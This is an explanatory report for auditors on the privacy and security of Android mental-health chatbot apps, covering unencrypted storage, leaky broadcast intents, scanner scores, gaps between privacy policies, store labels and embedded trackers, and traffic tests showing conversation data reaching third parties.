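Android gives each app a private folder that other apps can't normally open. If an app stores conversations there unencrypted, someone could still read them from a backup or from a rooted phone, on which the owner or an attacker has removed Android's usual restrictions.

Iwaya and colleagues were able to run 19 of the apps they studied and inspect the files those apps created. Only four apps encrypted files, and none encrypted its databases. Fifteen stored personal information such as email addresses and passwords in files or databases that unintended readers could access. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker would need the phone itself, for instance by stealing it, and would then probably already know whose it was.

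They also found personal information from five apps in Android's system log and warned that other apps could read it. The warning overstates the risk on modern phones, because Android has blocked ordinary apps from reading each other's logs since version 4.1.

Files outside the private folder can be much easier to reach. *Brain drain*, an article by the antivirus company Kaspersky about Oversecured's scan, describes data that any other app on the phone could read. It suggests the data could include therapy exercises, personal notes and mood assessments. An attacker would only need to get an app onto the phone and would not need physical access to the device.

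Developers can protect sensitive files by keeping them in the app's private folder, encrypting them with a key held in Android's protected key store, and leaving them out of backups. Kaspersky also criticises most of the ten apps for not detecting rooted phones. This is a much smaller problem than leaving sensitive files readable, because root detection may deter some attackers, but one who has full control of the phone can often disable it.

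### Internal messages that other apps can receive

The parts of an Android app communicate through messages called intents. An app can also broadcast an intent to any part of any app that has registered to receive that type of message. Suppose CalmChat uses a broadcast to tell its mood diary about a new chat message:

```
Intent update = new Intent("com.example.calmchat.NEW_MESSAGE");
update.putExtra("text", "I have been having panic attacks");
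sendBroadcast(update);
```

The code specifies the type of message but no recipient. The maker of a malicious flashlight app could find the name `com.example.calmchat.NEW_MESSAGE` in CalmChat's APK and register the flashlight app to receive it. The flashlight app would need no dangerous permission, so Android would not ask the user for approval. On recent versions of Android, the flashlight app would generally have to be running when CalmChat sent the broadcast.

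Oversecured reports that some popular mental health apps had this flaw and that other apps could intercept conversations with AI therapists. SEI's *DRD03-J. Do not broadcast sensitive information using an implicit intent*, a coding rule from a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, warns against exactly this practice. Android Developers recommends naming the receiving app, which takes one more line before the broadcast:

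`update.setPackage("com.example.calmchat");`

An app can also accept messages it should reject. If a developer marks a receiver as "exported", other apps can send it intents and may be able to trigger actions meant only for internal use. Android Developers' *Insecure broadcast receivers* advises setting `exported` to `false`. The audit of 272 apps counted 2,252 exported receivers, an average of more than eight per app, but this total includes legitimate uses. For example, Google's notification service has to reach a receiver in each app that uses it, and a permission can block other senders.

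Oversecured found a clearer fault in at least one mental health app. Ticong reports that the app turned text from outside the app into an intent and acted on it without checking its destination. An attacker might have used this to open internal screens that handled logins. According to Kaspersky, stolen login data could then have given access to the user's therapy records.

### Oversecured's 1,575 findings

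In January 2026, Oversecured's scanner reported 1,575 vulnerabilities in ten mental health apps: 54 of high severity, 538 medium and 983 low. Kaspersky calls the 54 "critical" in the text of its article but labels them "high" in its table. The table below gives the results for the three AI products and two other apps.

| App | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI therapy chatbot | 23 | 63 | 169 | 255 |
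| AI emotional health platform | 13 | 124 | 78 | 215 |
| AI CBT chatbot | 0 | 15 | 46 | 61 |
| Mood and habit tracker | 1 | 147 | 189 | 337 |
| Depression management tool | 0 | 66 | 91 | 157 |
| All ten apps | 54 | 538 | 983 | 1,575 |

Two of the three AI products account for two-thirds of the high-severity findings, while the other has none. The mood tracker has the most findings overall, but only one is high-severity. Ranking the apps by total findings would therefore put it ahead of the therapy chatbot, which has 23 high-severity findings.

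Oversecured has a commercial interest in these results, and its announcement ends by offering a free trial of the scanner it sells. The company did not name the apps and withheld the technical details because the flaws had not been fixed. This protects users from attackers, but outsiders can't check whether a high-severity finding exposed conversations or something trivial. The announcement also describes a hypothetical attack in which a flashlight or calculator app steals a message about panic attacks.

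Six of the ten apps told users that their data was "fully encrypted and securely protected", according to Kaspersky. But an app can encrypt everything it sends to its server and still broadcast the same text to other apps on the phone.

### Why counts and scores don't measure privacy

Severity labels mean different things in different tools. Oversecured found an average of 5.4 high-severity problems per app. The free scanner OWASP Mobile Audit found an average of 2,194 per app in 95 of the apps studied for *Your Doctor is Spying on You*, and 11,345 in one app. The samples differ, but the roughly 400-fold gap is almost certainly due to how the scanners count problems.

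MobSF combines its findings into a score out of 100. Iwaya and colleagues describe the formula it used at the time of their study:

score = 100 − 15 × (high findings) − 10 × (warnings) + 5 × (good practices)

In MobSF's score, three good practices offset one high-severity flaw, regardless of what the flaw exposed. MobSF also replaced any score below 0 with 10, which could make a worse app look better. For example, an app with five high-severity findings and two warnings scored 5. One more warning would have lowered its score to −5, which MobSF would have reported as 10.

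Under this formula, 20 of the 27 apps were at "critical" risk and four at "high" risk. MobSF has since changed its scoring, so comparing these results with newer ones can't show whether health apps have improved. Newer scores for the 272 healthcare apps ranged from 35 to 60 and averaged 47. Georgiou and colleagues report a range of 42 to 56 and an average of 49.9 for their 25 mental health apps. In their view, apps with scores this close together differ little.

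Rocky shared the top score despite its exposed Amazon key. The score doesn't depend on whether the code that triggered a warning handles a therapy conversation or a background image. An app with well-written code could score highly and still send every message to an advertising company.

### Ranking the findings

An auditor can rank weaknesses more usefully by what data each one exposes, what access an attacker needs, and what evidence there is that the app uses the weak code or setting with real data. The table shows some of the findings assessed by these criteria.

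| Finding | Data at risk | Access required | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts without a recipient (Oversecured) | Conversations with AI therapists | A malicious app on the same phone | Reported by the company, details withheld |
| Unencrypted traffic allowed to App8's server | Possibly health information | A position on the user's network | Setting only; the apps used HTTPS in tests |
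| Remote debugging in App13 | Content of embedded web pages | The unlocked phone and a computer | Developer confirmed the source, but the pages' content is unknown |
| App4 runs on Android 4.1 | Potentially anything on the phone | An old phone and a working attack | Number of users with such phones unknown |
| Test addresses in App1 | Probably none | Not applicable | Setting only |

The auditor can rank findings that expose no personal data, such as App1's, lowest. Among the rest, conversations and screening answers matter more than technical details, and a weakness that strangers can exploit remotely matters more than one that requires access to the phone. A database of conversations that anyone on the internet can read would therefore rank above everything in the table. The broadcasts Oversecured reported would come next if the auditor could confirm them.

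Weak evidence is a reason to investigate further before ranking a finding low. For App8, the auditor could search the code for HTTP addresses on the exempted server. If the chat screen used one, the finding would rank much higher. Reporting the data, access and evidence separately would help, because adding them into a single number would recreate the problem with MobSF's score.

The order also depends on who the user fears. For most people, an attack that requires their unlocked phone is unlikely. But someone who tells a chatbot about a controlling partner may live with that partner, who may also know the phone's PIN. For that user, an unencrypted diary on the phone could be more dangerous than a weakness that only a skilled stranger on the same Wi-Fi network could exploit.

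## Comparing the app with its privacy policy and store label

An app's files show what it may collect and whose code it carries. An auditor checks whether the developer tells users about this by comparing the files with the privacy policy, the Data Safety section on Google Play and any promises on the sign-up screens. The disclosure gap is the difference between what an audit detects in an app and what the policy discloses.

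### Saving the policy that matches the app

A developer can change a policy at any time without updating the app. On 15 November 2026, Georgiou and colleagues told the developers of the 25 apps in their study what they had found. Three days later, Hapday's developer updated its policy to name the analytics, attribution and AI companies it uses. An auditor who compared the July version of the app with the new policy would find a smaller gap between the two than users faced in July.

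The researchers saved each policy on 27 July from the link on the app's Google Play page. They downloaded the apps the same month. NeuroFit's policy was offline, so they used an Internet Archive copy from May with the same effective date as the live version.

The team first posted its paper in May 2026, before collecting these files. Press reports based on that version therefore give different figures from the November version, which replaced it.

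### Deciding what counts as disclosure

Suppose CalmChat contains Google's analytics SDK and AppsFlyer's attribution SDK. Whether its policy discloses them depends on how specific the auditor expects it to be:

| Standard | Sentence that would meet it |
|---|---|
| Any mention of recipients | "We may share data with third parties." |
| Type of recipient | "We share usage data with analytics and advertising companies." |
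| Named recipient | "We share usage data with Google and AppsFlyer." |

Georgiou and colleagues counted a tracker as disclosed only if it was named, but for a permission they required only a mention of the kind of data. The word "photographs", for example, would cover the camera permission.

### Extracting the claims

Developers describe the same practice in many different ways, so a keyword search misses indirect disclosures. The researchers used a keyword search as a first pass and then gave each policy to two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the policy covers photos or video, whether it covers audio, whether it names an AI provider, whether it names a tracker, and whether it covers sharing data with advertisers.

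Under the prompt's rules, phrases such as "AI-powered" and "analytics services" did not count as names. For every "yes", the models had to quote the supporting passage so that a person could check the answer quickly.

Two of the researchers answered the same questions by hand. Headspace and Headspace Care share a policy, so there were 24 policies and 120 answers. The two researchers agreed on 110 and settled the other ten by rereading the policies. They also corrected one answer that both had got wrong.

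### Measuring agreement

Two people who guessed would also agree on some answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of answers on which the two people agreed, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them answered "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The researchers agreed on 110 of 120 answers, or 91.7%, and report a kappa of 0.83. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 51%:

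κ = (0.917 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.83

The F1 score compares a model's answers with the ones the researchers settled on. It combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right, with recall, the share of the true "yes" answers that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On whether a policy named any trackers, each model had a published precision of 1, recall of 0.93 and F1 of 0.97. These scores imply that 15 policies named at least one tracker and that each model found 14 of them with no false alarms. Averaged over the five questions, F1 was 0.97 for Gemini and 0.98 for GPT-5.4. Together, the models gave seven wrong answers out of 240.

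Some errors came from the documents' layout. NeuroFit publishes its terms of use on the same page as its policy, and both models took a passage about audio from the terms. Stoic's policy text names no trackers, but an accompanying table of cookie preferences lists Amplitude, which both models missed.

Others came from contradictions within a policy. Wysa's policy denies selling or sharing data with advertisers but also mentions using Meta Ads Manager to create and measure advertisements. Gemini recorded only the denial. An auditor should report both statements, because neither "yes" nor "no" describes such a policy well.

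The F1 scores are good evidence that the models can answer these five questions. They are weaker evidence that the item-by-item comparison that follows is accurate, because recognising that a policy names some tracker is easier than working out which of an app's 11 trackers it names.

A person still has to check the automated comparison of permissions with policies. It first flagged 30 cases in which a policy seemed to omit a permission, but the researchers reread the policies and found that seven were false alarms. Hapday's policy, for example, disclosed step and sleep tracking in words that the model had not matched to the permission. Two other false alarms concerned the policy that Headspace and Headspace Care share, which lists "audio recordings, voicemails, photographs". These two errors are hard to reconcile with the validation, in which both models found every policy that covered photos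 or audio.

### The gap for trackers and permissions

Georgiou and colleagues then compared each detected tracker and each camera or microphone permission with the app's privacy policy. The table shows six of the apps and the total for all 25.

| App | Trackers detected | Trackers named | Camera and microphone permissions declared | Permissions disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 21 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
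| Aura | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Replika | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| MindDoc | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Rosebud | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Limbic | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All 25 apps | 127 | 19 | 33 | 20 |

The policies name 19 of 127 trackers (15%) and disclose 20 of 33 permissions (61%). Limbic is the only app whose policy names all its trackers, but the policy omits the microphone permission that Intercom's SDK added. Talkie's policy discloses both of the app's permissions but names none of its 21 trackers.

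Talkie affects the tracker total more than any other app. Without it, the policies name 19 of 106 trackers, or 18%. Averaging the apps' individual shares, which also limits the influence of apps with many trackers, gives 20%. All three figures are low, and 13 of the 25 policies name none of the trackers in their apps.

The number of unnamed trackers also depends on what counts as one tracker. Six of the nine apps with Facebook's SDK do not name Facebook in their policies. Because the scanner lists Facebook Login and Facebook Share separately, Facebook accounts for 12 of the 108 unnamed trackers.

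Some of the 13 undisclosed permissions are more serious than others. Rosebud uses the microphone for voice journals and Youper uses the camera for profile photos, but neither app's policy mentions this data. The developers of Limbic and Noah say their apps don't use the undisclosed permission, so removing it from the manifest would fix the mismatch with the policy.

The researchers found ten more cases in which policies omitted other dangerous permissions, including calendar access in four apps. In total, 17 of the 25 apps had at least one permission that the policy did not cover.

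### If naming the type of recipient is enough

The GDPR requires companies to disclose "the recipients or categories of recipients" of personal data. A developer could argue that a phrase like "analytics providers" is sufficient, and that counting only recipients listed by name exaggerates how much the policy leaves out.

Georgiou and colleagues did not recalculate the gap on this basis, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Of the 20 apps they could fully use, seven (7 Cups, Ash, Hapday, Pi, Replika, Talkie and Yana) had at least three trackers each and described recipients only in general terms. Together, these seven contain 51 trackers. If the general terms covered all 51, the policies would disclose 70 of 127 trackers, or 55%. The share could be higher, since other policies may name some recipients and describe the rest by type.

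This would almost remove the contrast between trackers and permissions. The researchers are right that the difference between 15% and 61% is far too large to come from extraction errors, but much of it may come from using a stricter standard for trackers than for permissions.

The 55% figure probably makes some of the apps look better than they are. "Analytics services" describes Firebase Analytics fairly well, but a Talkie user couldn't learn from it that the app contains code from several advertising networks. An auditor could accept a type of recipient only if it matches what the SDK does, so a disclosure would have to mention advertising to cover an advertising network.

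Names are still more useful than types to someone who wants to act on a policy. A user who knows that AppsFlyer receives data can read AppsFlyer's terms or ask it to delete the data. The best solution is for an auditor to publish both the number of trackers covered by name and the number covered by type.

### Which AI companies receive conversations

An APK rarely reveals which AI provider answers a user's messages, because the request usually goes through the developer's backend. The privacy policy may be the only public source of this information.

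Georgiou and colleagues report that 14 of the 25 apps have policies that mention processing by third-party AI. Five name the providers:

- **Rosebud:** OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq
- **Stoic:** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini
- **Aura:** Anthropic
- **Yana:** OpenAI
- **Youper:** OpenAI

The other nine (BetterUp, Clarity, Hapday, Headspace, Noah, Pi, Replika, Rocky and Wysa) use general terms such as "AI services" or "large language models". The count of 14 appears to be one too low because it includes Headspace but not Headspace Care, although the two share a policy and offer the same AI companion, Ebb.

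Hapday's July policy referred only to "AI", a general term that can cover several providers. The November version names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among Hapday's providers and explains what data each may receive.

Talkie, Ash and NeuroFit offer an AI chatbot as their main feature, but their policies don't mention third-party AI. This may be an omission, or the developers may run their own models. An auditor can't tell which from the policy or the APK.

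A policy's list of named companies can also be incomplete. Rosebud's policy does not name Google, but the list of models that its app downloads includes Gemma, a Google model. Gemma is an open model that other companies can run, so its presence on the list doesn't show that Google receives journal entries.

### Training on conversations

Many users will want to know whether a company trains AI models on what they write. Georgiou and colleagues found that the policies differ widely:

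| Position on training | Apps |
|---|---|
| User content may be used for training | 7 Cups, Noah, Pi, Youper |
| Ruled out | Stoic, Wysa |
| Partly ruled out | BetterUp (general-purpose models), Replika (third-party models) |
| AI mentioned, but not training | Aura, Clarity, Hapday, Headspace, Rocky, Rosebud, Yana |

Replika's developer trains its own safety algorithms on anonymised parts of messages. Noah's policy lets the company use content to "train, refine, and improve" models, and Youper's policy lets Youper analyse conversations for "model training, and fine-tuning".

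Seven policies don't mention whether companies may train on conversations. This doesn't show that the companies do so, because a developer's contract with an AI provider may forbid it. But Rosebud, for instance, tells users that three AI companies may process their journals, and doesn't tell them what those companies may do with the journals afterwards.

The table groups together training by the app's developer and training by its AI provider. A developer might promise not to train its own models on users' messages while its provider keeps them for training, or the reverse. A clear policy would cover both. Static analysis can't confirm whether either company keeps such a promise, since any training takes place on the companies' servers.

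Training a model on user data also limits what deletion can achieve. Georgiou and colleagues point out that a company can't reliably remove specific information from a trained model without costly retraining. If the company has already trained a model on someone's Youper conversations, deleting their account may therefore not remove the conversations' influence on the model.

### Retention and deletion

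Wairimu and Iwaya found that the policies of 12 of their 16 chatbots included a retention statement, which says how long the company keeps users' data. *Can I Trust This Chatbot?* (Yener, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 healthcare chatbots and found that only five of the policies (41%) gave a storage period. The results probably differ because of the studies' criteria as well as the apps they examined, since Yener and colleagues looked for an exact period. A looser test would also count statements such as "We keep your data for as long as necessary," which tell users very little.

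*Data Privacy and Security Analysis for Mental Health Chatbot Applications* (Biswas, Zulfiker and colleagues, 2025) studied ten apps with more than 50,000 downloads each. According to Wairimu and Iwaya's summary, most had no clear retention policy, and the exception was Ada, a symptom checker.

Georgiou and colleagues recorded how each developer lets people delete their data. Eight of the 25 apps offer deletion inside the app. In Pi, the user types "!delete" into the chat. Fifteen offer only an email address, so people who request deletion create a new record in their email account of having used a therapy app. CBT Guide's developer describes no deletion method, though the app does not require an account.

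If an app lets people create an account, Google requires it to let them delete the account both inside the app and through a web link. Some of the 15 apps may therefore have a deletion button that their policies don't mention, while others may be breaking Google's rule. An auditor with a test account can look for the button, then check whether the account still works after deletion. Neither step would show whether copies of the data remain in backups or with an AI provider.

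### Complete policies and accurate ones

Wairimu and Iwaya checked the 16 policies against Google Play's requirements. These include a privacy contact, the types of data collected and shared, security practices, retention, deletion and a publicly accessible page. Eleven apps met every requirement and five did not:

- **App6** lacked a description of how the company secures data.
- **App7** lacked developer information, an accessible policy, and statements on security, retention and deletion.
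- **App9** lacked retention and deletion statements.
- **App12** lacked developer information, an accessible policy, and retention and deletion statements.
- **App16** lacked a retention statement.

The pass rate was 11 in 16 (69%), whereas only 46 of 5,057 Android apps (0.9%) fully complied in an earlier study by Verderame and colleagues, cited in the paper. The gap is so large that the two teams almost certainly applied the requirements differently.

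This kind of check can quickly find a missing policy and show whether a policy covers a subject, but it can't show whether the policy's contents are true. Comparing the policy with the APK can reveal inaccuracies. App16 passed on data sharing because its policy includes a section on third parties. That section mentions only the payment company Stripe and Google Play services, but the scanner found 15 trackers in the app. App3, App14 and App15 met all the requirements although their policies don't explain why the apps need the camera.

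### What users see when they sign up

Few people look for a privacy policy on their own, so what the app shows them before they hand over information matters. Yener and colleagues created test accounts on 12 apps, including Wysa, Youper, Ada and a health chatbot within ChatGPT. Half showed a privacy policy during sign-up. Two apps let users turn off data sharing at that stage, and seven required an email address.

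These results are less certain than the percentages make them appear. The two main evaluators tested their checklist on one app, agreed with a kappa of 0.66, and clarified the unclear items. They then divided the remaining apps between them, so only one person assessed each. They found no difference in privacy features between iPhone and Android, but they examined six apps on one platform and six different apps on the other, rather than both versions of the same apps.

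Sign-up screens may also promise privacy. Georgiou and colleagues found such promises in four apps and argue that the apps' practices contradict many of them, since all four apps contain trackers that their policies don't name. Happify's policy names two of its 11 trackers, Aura's names one of 11, and Wysa's and Youper's each name one of three.

Finding an unnamed tracker is not enough to show that a promise is false. Aura, for example, promised not to share users' answers. An analytics SDK that records only which screens a person opened would not break that promise, though it might reveal that the person had reached a screen about depression. To show a breach, an auditor would have to find an answer in the data sent to another company.

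The developers' own policies provide stronger evidence in two cases. Youper's first screens describe conversations as "private and safe", but its policy allows the company to send user data to OpenAI and to use conversations for training. Aura's policy discloses that messages go to Anthropic. A new user would have no reason to think Aura's promise covers only the sign-up answers, though the company could argue that it does. Wysa's promise applies only to nicknames.

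### What the Data Safety section leaves out

The Data Safety section is easier to read than a policy, and users can see it before they install the app. It divides data into 14 categories, such as "Health and fitness" and "Messages", and the developer declares which types the app collects and which it shares. Google does not systematically verify these declarations.

Google's definitions of "collected" and "shared" are narrower than the everyday meanings. These examples show how they would apply to CalmChat:

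| What CalmChat does | What the developer must declare |
|---|---|
| Reads the step count and uses it only on the phone | Nothing |
| Sends a message to its server, answers it and keeps no copy | Nothing, if the server holds the message only in memory and only for as long as the answer takes |
| Stores conversations on its server | Data collected |
| Sends conversations to an AI provider that processes them only on CalmChat's behalf | Data collected, if either company stores them, but not data shared |
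| Sends the advertising ID to a company that builds profiles across many apps | Data collected and shared |

A chatbot's store page can therefore correctly state "No data shared with third parties" while its privacy policy names OpenAI as a recipient. Someone who reads only the store page would probably conclude that nobody outside the company processes their messages.

The categories also overlap. A message such as "I have been having panic attacks" could count as chat content under "Messages", as symptoms under "Health and fitness", or as an open-ended response under "App activity". If one developer chooses "Messages" and another chooses "Health and fitness", a comparison by category will show a difference even though the apps do the same thing.

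### How often labels and policies disagree

In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) compared the privacy policies and Data Safety sections of 6,051 apps of all kinds. They used a language model to extract the data types described in each policy, with F1 scores of 0.92 for collection and 0.91 for sharing. The policy and the Data Safety section differed in 33% of the comparisons for collection and 31% for sharing.

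The store label was usually less complete than the privacy policy. In 26% of comparisons on data sharing, the label omitted something that was in the policy, while the policy omitted something that was on the label in 5%.

Kappa is useful here because most apps don't share most types of data, so the policy and label can often agree just by leaving a category out. Agreement was slightly higher on sharing than on collection (69% against 67%), but kappa was only 0.16 for sharing, compared with 0.31 for collection. What a policy discloses about sharing therefore does little to predict what the label discloses.

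Some of the disagreement comes from the method. If a policy contained only a general statement such as "we may share your information", the researchers treated the app as sharing every type of data it collected. They tried other ways of handling such statements and still found a marked difference between sharing and collection. But Google's exemption for service providers, which the researchers call a loophole, means many of the remaining mismatched labels could be correct.

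The study also reports that more than 90% of apps had at least one omission on the label. This sounds worse than it is, because each app had 14 chances to produce a mismatch. If every label and policy agreed but the model misclassified 5% of the categories at random, about half of the apps would still appear to have a mismatch (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Khatun and colleagues don't give separate results for chatbots. "Health and fitness" data had a relatively low mismatch rate, but most apps in such a broad sample have no health data to declare. Sleep trackers and fitness and wellness apps were among the 20 app types with the highest average risk scores, which give more weight to mismatches involving sensitive data.

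Wairimu and Iwaya report that Biswas and colleagues studied ten mental health chatbots and found that Ada, Youper and Yana collect the most data and that Ada shares the most. If this ranking relies on the developers' own declarations, it may partly reflect how honest they were. A developer who fills in the form carefully will look worse than one who leaves boxes empty, and Ada was also the app with the clear retention policy.

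### How definitions change the result

Other studies report even more inaccurate labels. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their practices in the Data Safety section. Nguyen and colleagues compared labels with the permissions that users had granted and found that only 16% of 2,347 apps were fully consistent.

The 16% figure depends on a very broad definition of inconsistency. The researchers' tool reports a problem if an app has a permission without declaring the matching data, but Google requires no declaration if the app uses that data only on the phone. The tool also reports a problem if the developer declares data for which the app has no permission. An app needs no permission to collect what users type into a chatbot, so if CalmChat's developer honestly declared "Messages" and "Personal info", the tool would report both declarations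 as inconsistencies.

*The PIONEER Project* (Althaus, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that work on the Data Safety section "revealed fewer discrepancies than previously reported when applying refined definitions". The paper gives no figures, but Google's exemptions would lead one to expect fewer discrepancies under narrower definitions.

Labels still contain errors, including both under-reporting and over-reporting. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) compared the labels of 20 apps with data types extracted from their code, screens and permissions. It presents Signal as an example of under-reporting and Instagram as an example of over-reporting. Khatun and colleagues found labels that are wrong under any interpretation. Among 3,111 apps without a privacy policy link, 24% were labelled as sharing data but collecting none, although an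 app generally has to send data off the phone to share it.

For a health chatbot, the auditor can start with the types of data that the app must handle to work. If the app saves chat history to users' accounts, the developer stores their conversations, and a label that declares no data collected under "Messages", "Health and fitness" or "App activity" is very likely wrong. A label that declares no sharing is harder to challenge, because the auditor would need to know what the AI provider and each SDK company may do with the data, and those terms are often in contracts that outsiders can't see.

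## Checking the findings against running apps

An auditor has to use the app on a phone and record its traffic to find out whether its tracking code runs and whether anything the user types reaches other companies.

### Capturing the traffic

Suppose an auditor wants to test CalmChat. They set up a phone with no personal data on it, open an account under an invented name and start recording. They then use the main features as an ordinary user would, answering the screening questions, having a conversation, logging a mood and opening an exercise. If they skip a feature, the recording will leave out any company that only that feature contacts.

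The simplest kind of recording is a list of connections. A phone normally looks up a server by name before contacting it, and apps usually send that name unencrypted when they open an encrypted connection. The auditor can therefore record entries like these:

```
CalmChat → api.calmchat.example
CalmChat → events.adcompany.example
```

The second entry establishes that CalmChat contacted an advertising company, but not what it sent. To read the contents, the auditor routes the traffic through an intercepting proxy, a program that poses as the server to the app and as the app to the server. The proxy decrypts each message, saves a copy and encrypts it again before passing it on. The connection to the advertising company might turn out to contain this:

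`{"event": "screen_view", "screen": "MoodDiary", "advertising_id": "7f3a…"}`

Georgiou and colleagues used both methods on a Samsung phone between 31 July and 5 August 2026. Their connection recorder also logged which app had opened each connection, which matters because a phone sends a lot of traffic of its own. Myers and colleagues, who tested thousands of apps automatically, had to separate each app's traffic from that of Google's services on the same phone. Filtering out Google's traffic removed about 75% of the false positives in their validation data.

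### Certificate pinning

An intercepting proxy works only if the app accepts the proxy's certificate in place of the server's. By default, an app accepts a certificate from any authority it trusts. With certificate pinning, the developer specifies in the app which certificate or key the server must have, so the app won't connect through the proxy.

Pinning protects users from attackers who have obtained a fraudulent certificate, so it isn't evidence that a developer is hiding something. But it also makes the traffic of some well-protected apps harder for auditors to read, so findings about what apps send may come disproportionately from apps with weaker protection.

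Georgiou and colleagues read the traffic of eight apps by running modified copies, which might behave differently from the originals. For the other 12 apps they could fully use, they left the apps unchanged and recorded only the connections. One of these, Wysa, shuts down if it detects tampering. The connection lists are less detailed, but they come from the same software that users have.

The choice of phone also affects how much an auditor can test. Wairimu and Iwaya used a simulated phone, and three of their 16 chatbots would not run on it. Seven of the other 13 crashed often, so some of their features may have gone untested. The automated test flagged three apps for unencrypted traffic, but Wairimu and Iwaya checked manually and found that all three used HTTPS.

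### Tracing a marked phrase

An auditor can follow a conversation by entering a marked phrase in an app and searching the app's traffic for it, but only if the traffic is readable. Georgiou and colleagues entered such a phrase in 12 apps. Eleven had an AI chatbot, and the other, 7 Cups, connects people with volunteer listeners and therapists. The researchers could search the traffic of only five apps (7 Cups, Noah, Rocky, Rosebud and Talkie), and all five sent the phrase to their own servers.

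One would expect this from an app whose backend handles its conversations. The researchers report no case of the phrase reaching a tracker, but this is weak reassurance because they did not establish what data each tracker received and could not search the encrypted traffic of the other seven apps.

Searching for a marked phrase can also miss text that the service writes about a conversation. If a user tells CalmChat about their panic attacks and includes the phrase, the service might name the conversation "Coping with panic attacks", and that title could reach an analytics company without the phrase. Similarly, Rocky's speech requests contain the chatbot's words rather than the user's. An auditor should therefore write down the titles and replies shown on screen and search for those too.

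The search can fail even if the phrase is in the traffic, because an app may compress or separately encrypt its messages. Using a different phrase for each feature also lets the auditor tell whether a phrase found in a tracker's traffic came from the chat, the journal or the mood diary.

### Trackers in the files and in the traffic

All 20 apps that Georgiou and colleagues could fully use contacted at least one tracker, and 19 contacted one that their privacy policy didn't name. Fourteen contacted an advertising or attribution service. The other six (7 Cups, MindDoc, NeuroFit, Noah, Stoic and Youper) contacted only analytics and crash-reporting services.

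The researchers' scan of the files had detected 111 trackers in these 20 apps, or 102 if Facebook Login and Facebook Share count as one. When run, the apps contacted 77 of the 102, or about three-quarters. Ten apps contacted every tracker the scan had found in them. The table shows six of the 20 apps, with Facebook counted once.

| App | Trackers in the files | Trackers also in the traffic |
|---|---|---|
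| Talkie | 20 | 13 |
| Aura | 10 | 8 |
| Happify | 10 | 4 |
| MindDoc | 5 | 2 |
| Clarity | 4 | 4 |
| Rosebud | 3 | 3 |

In this sample, finding a tracker's code in an app was a fairly good sign that the app would contact the tracker. Facebook is the clearest example, since all nine apps with its SDK contacted it, including the six that did not offer a Facebook login.

The trackers that did not appear in the traffic may be inactive, or they may run only in circumstances the test didn't produce. An advertising SDK, for example, might contact its maker only when the app is about to show an ad. The auditor should describe such a tracker as "present but not observed", not as a false alarm.

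The published list of contacts covers only trackers that the scan had already found, so the comparison can check those findings but can't show how many trackers the scan missed.

Wairimu and Iwaya looked for trackers that appeared only at runtime. Static and runtime analysis found the same trackers in nine of the 13 chatbots they could run and different sets in the other four. The largest reported difference was in App7, which had six trackers in its files but 14 at runtime. The researchers name nine new ones, including trackers from the advertising companies Criteo, OpenX and Taboola. Six plus nine is 15, so at least one tracker from the files did not appear when the app ran.

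Advertising exchanges probably explain many of App7's extra trackers, since they can bring in companies that have no code in the app. Those companies may change from day to day.

The paper is inconsistent about which method found more trackers overall. Its discussion says static analysis did, but the example it gives, App7, had more at runtime. It also describes the 15 trackers in App16 as a runtime finding, whereas the results list them under static analysis. The paper clearly reports nine matches in 13 apps, but gives no figures for the other three mismatches.

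Running an app can also reveal what kind of data a tracker receives. App1, for example, sent personal details to the notification service Braze. The researchers objected to the amount of data sent, though App1's privacy policy disclosed the practice.

### Whether phone apps send conversations to trackers

The most direct evidence that Android chatbots send conversation content to trackers comes from general-purpose assistants. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues studied nine services, eight of which have an Android app. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, lists the nine as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI.

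Three of the eight Android apps sent other companies material derived from conversations. The study counts links to conversations, titles, users' messages and screenshots as such material, so the three apps did not necessarily all send users' own words.

A conversation's title can reveal almost as much as a message. A link reveals little if the service checks who is opening it, but in some cases anyone with the link can open the conversation, according to *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, a summary from IMDEA Networks, the research institute behind the study. A tracker that received such a link could read the whole chat, although this doesn't show that any tracker did.

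The evidence on health apps concerns data other than conversations. Georgiou and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Girish and colleagues, which found that 57% of 1,548 Android health and fitness apps sent health data to other companies together with a persistent identifier. They also cite an older study, which found that 29 of 36 apps for depression and smoking cessation sent data to Google or Facebook.

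None of these studies documents an Android health chatbot sending a user's messages to an advertising company. The results from general-purpose assistants make this a realistic possibility, and it is hard to rule out because few health chatbots had readable traffic.

### What happens on chatbot websites

Evidence from websites is stronger, but it concerns a different technology. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026. They created accounts, sent messages on ordinary and sensitive subjects, and moved between conversations. They found that 21 chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent users' messages word for word. Both counts appear to be one too high because they treat iAsk's two modes as separate chatbots, while the total of 42 treats iAsk as one.

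The researchers used a specially instrumented browser to find out how the titles escaped. The usual sequence would work like this on a CalmChat website:

1. A user writes about their panic attacks, and the website names the conversation "Coping with panic attacks". It uses this as the title of the web page, which the browser displays on the tab.
2. The user opens another conversation and later returns to this one. The website's analytics script treats the return as a visit to a new page.
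3. The script reads the page's title and sends it to the analytics company, often with a cookie that identifies the browser.

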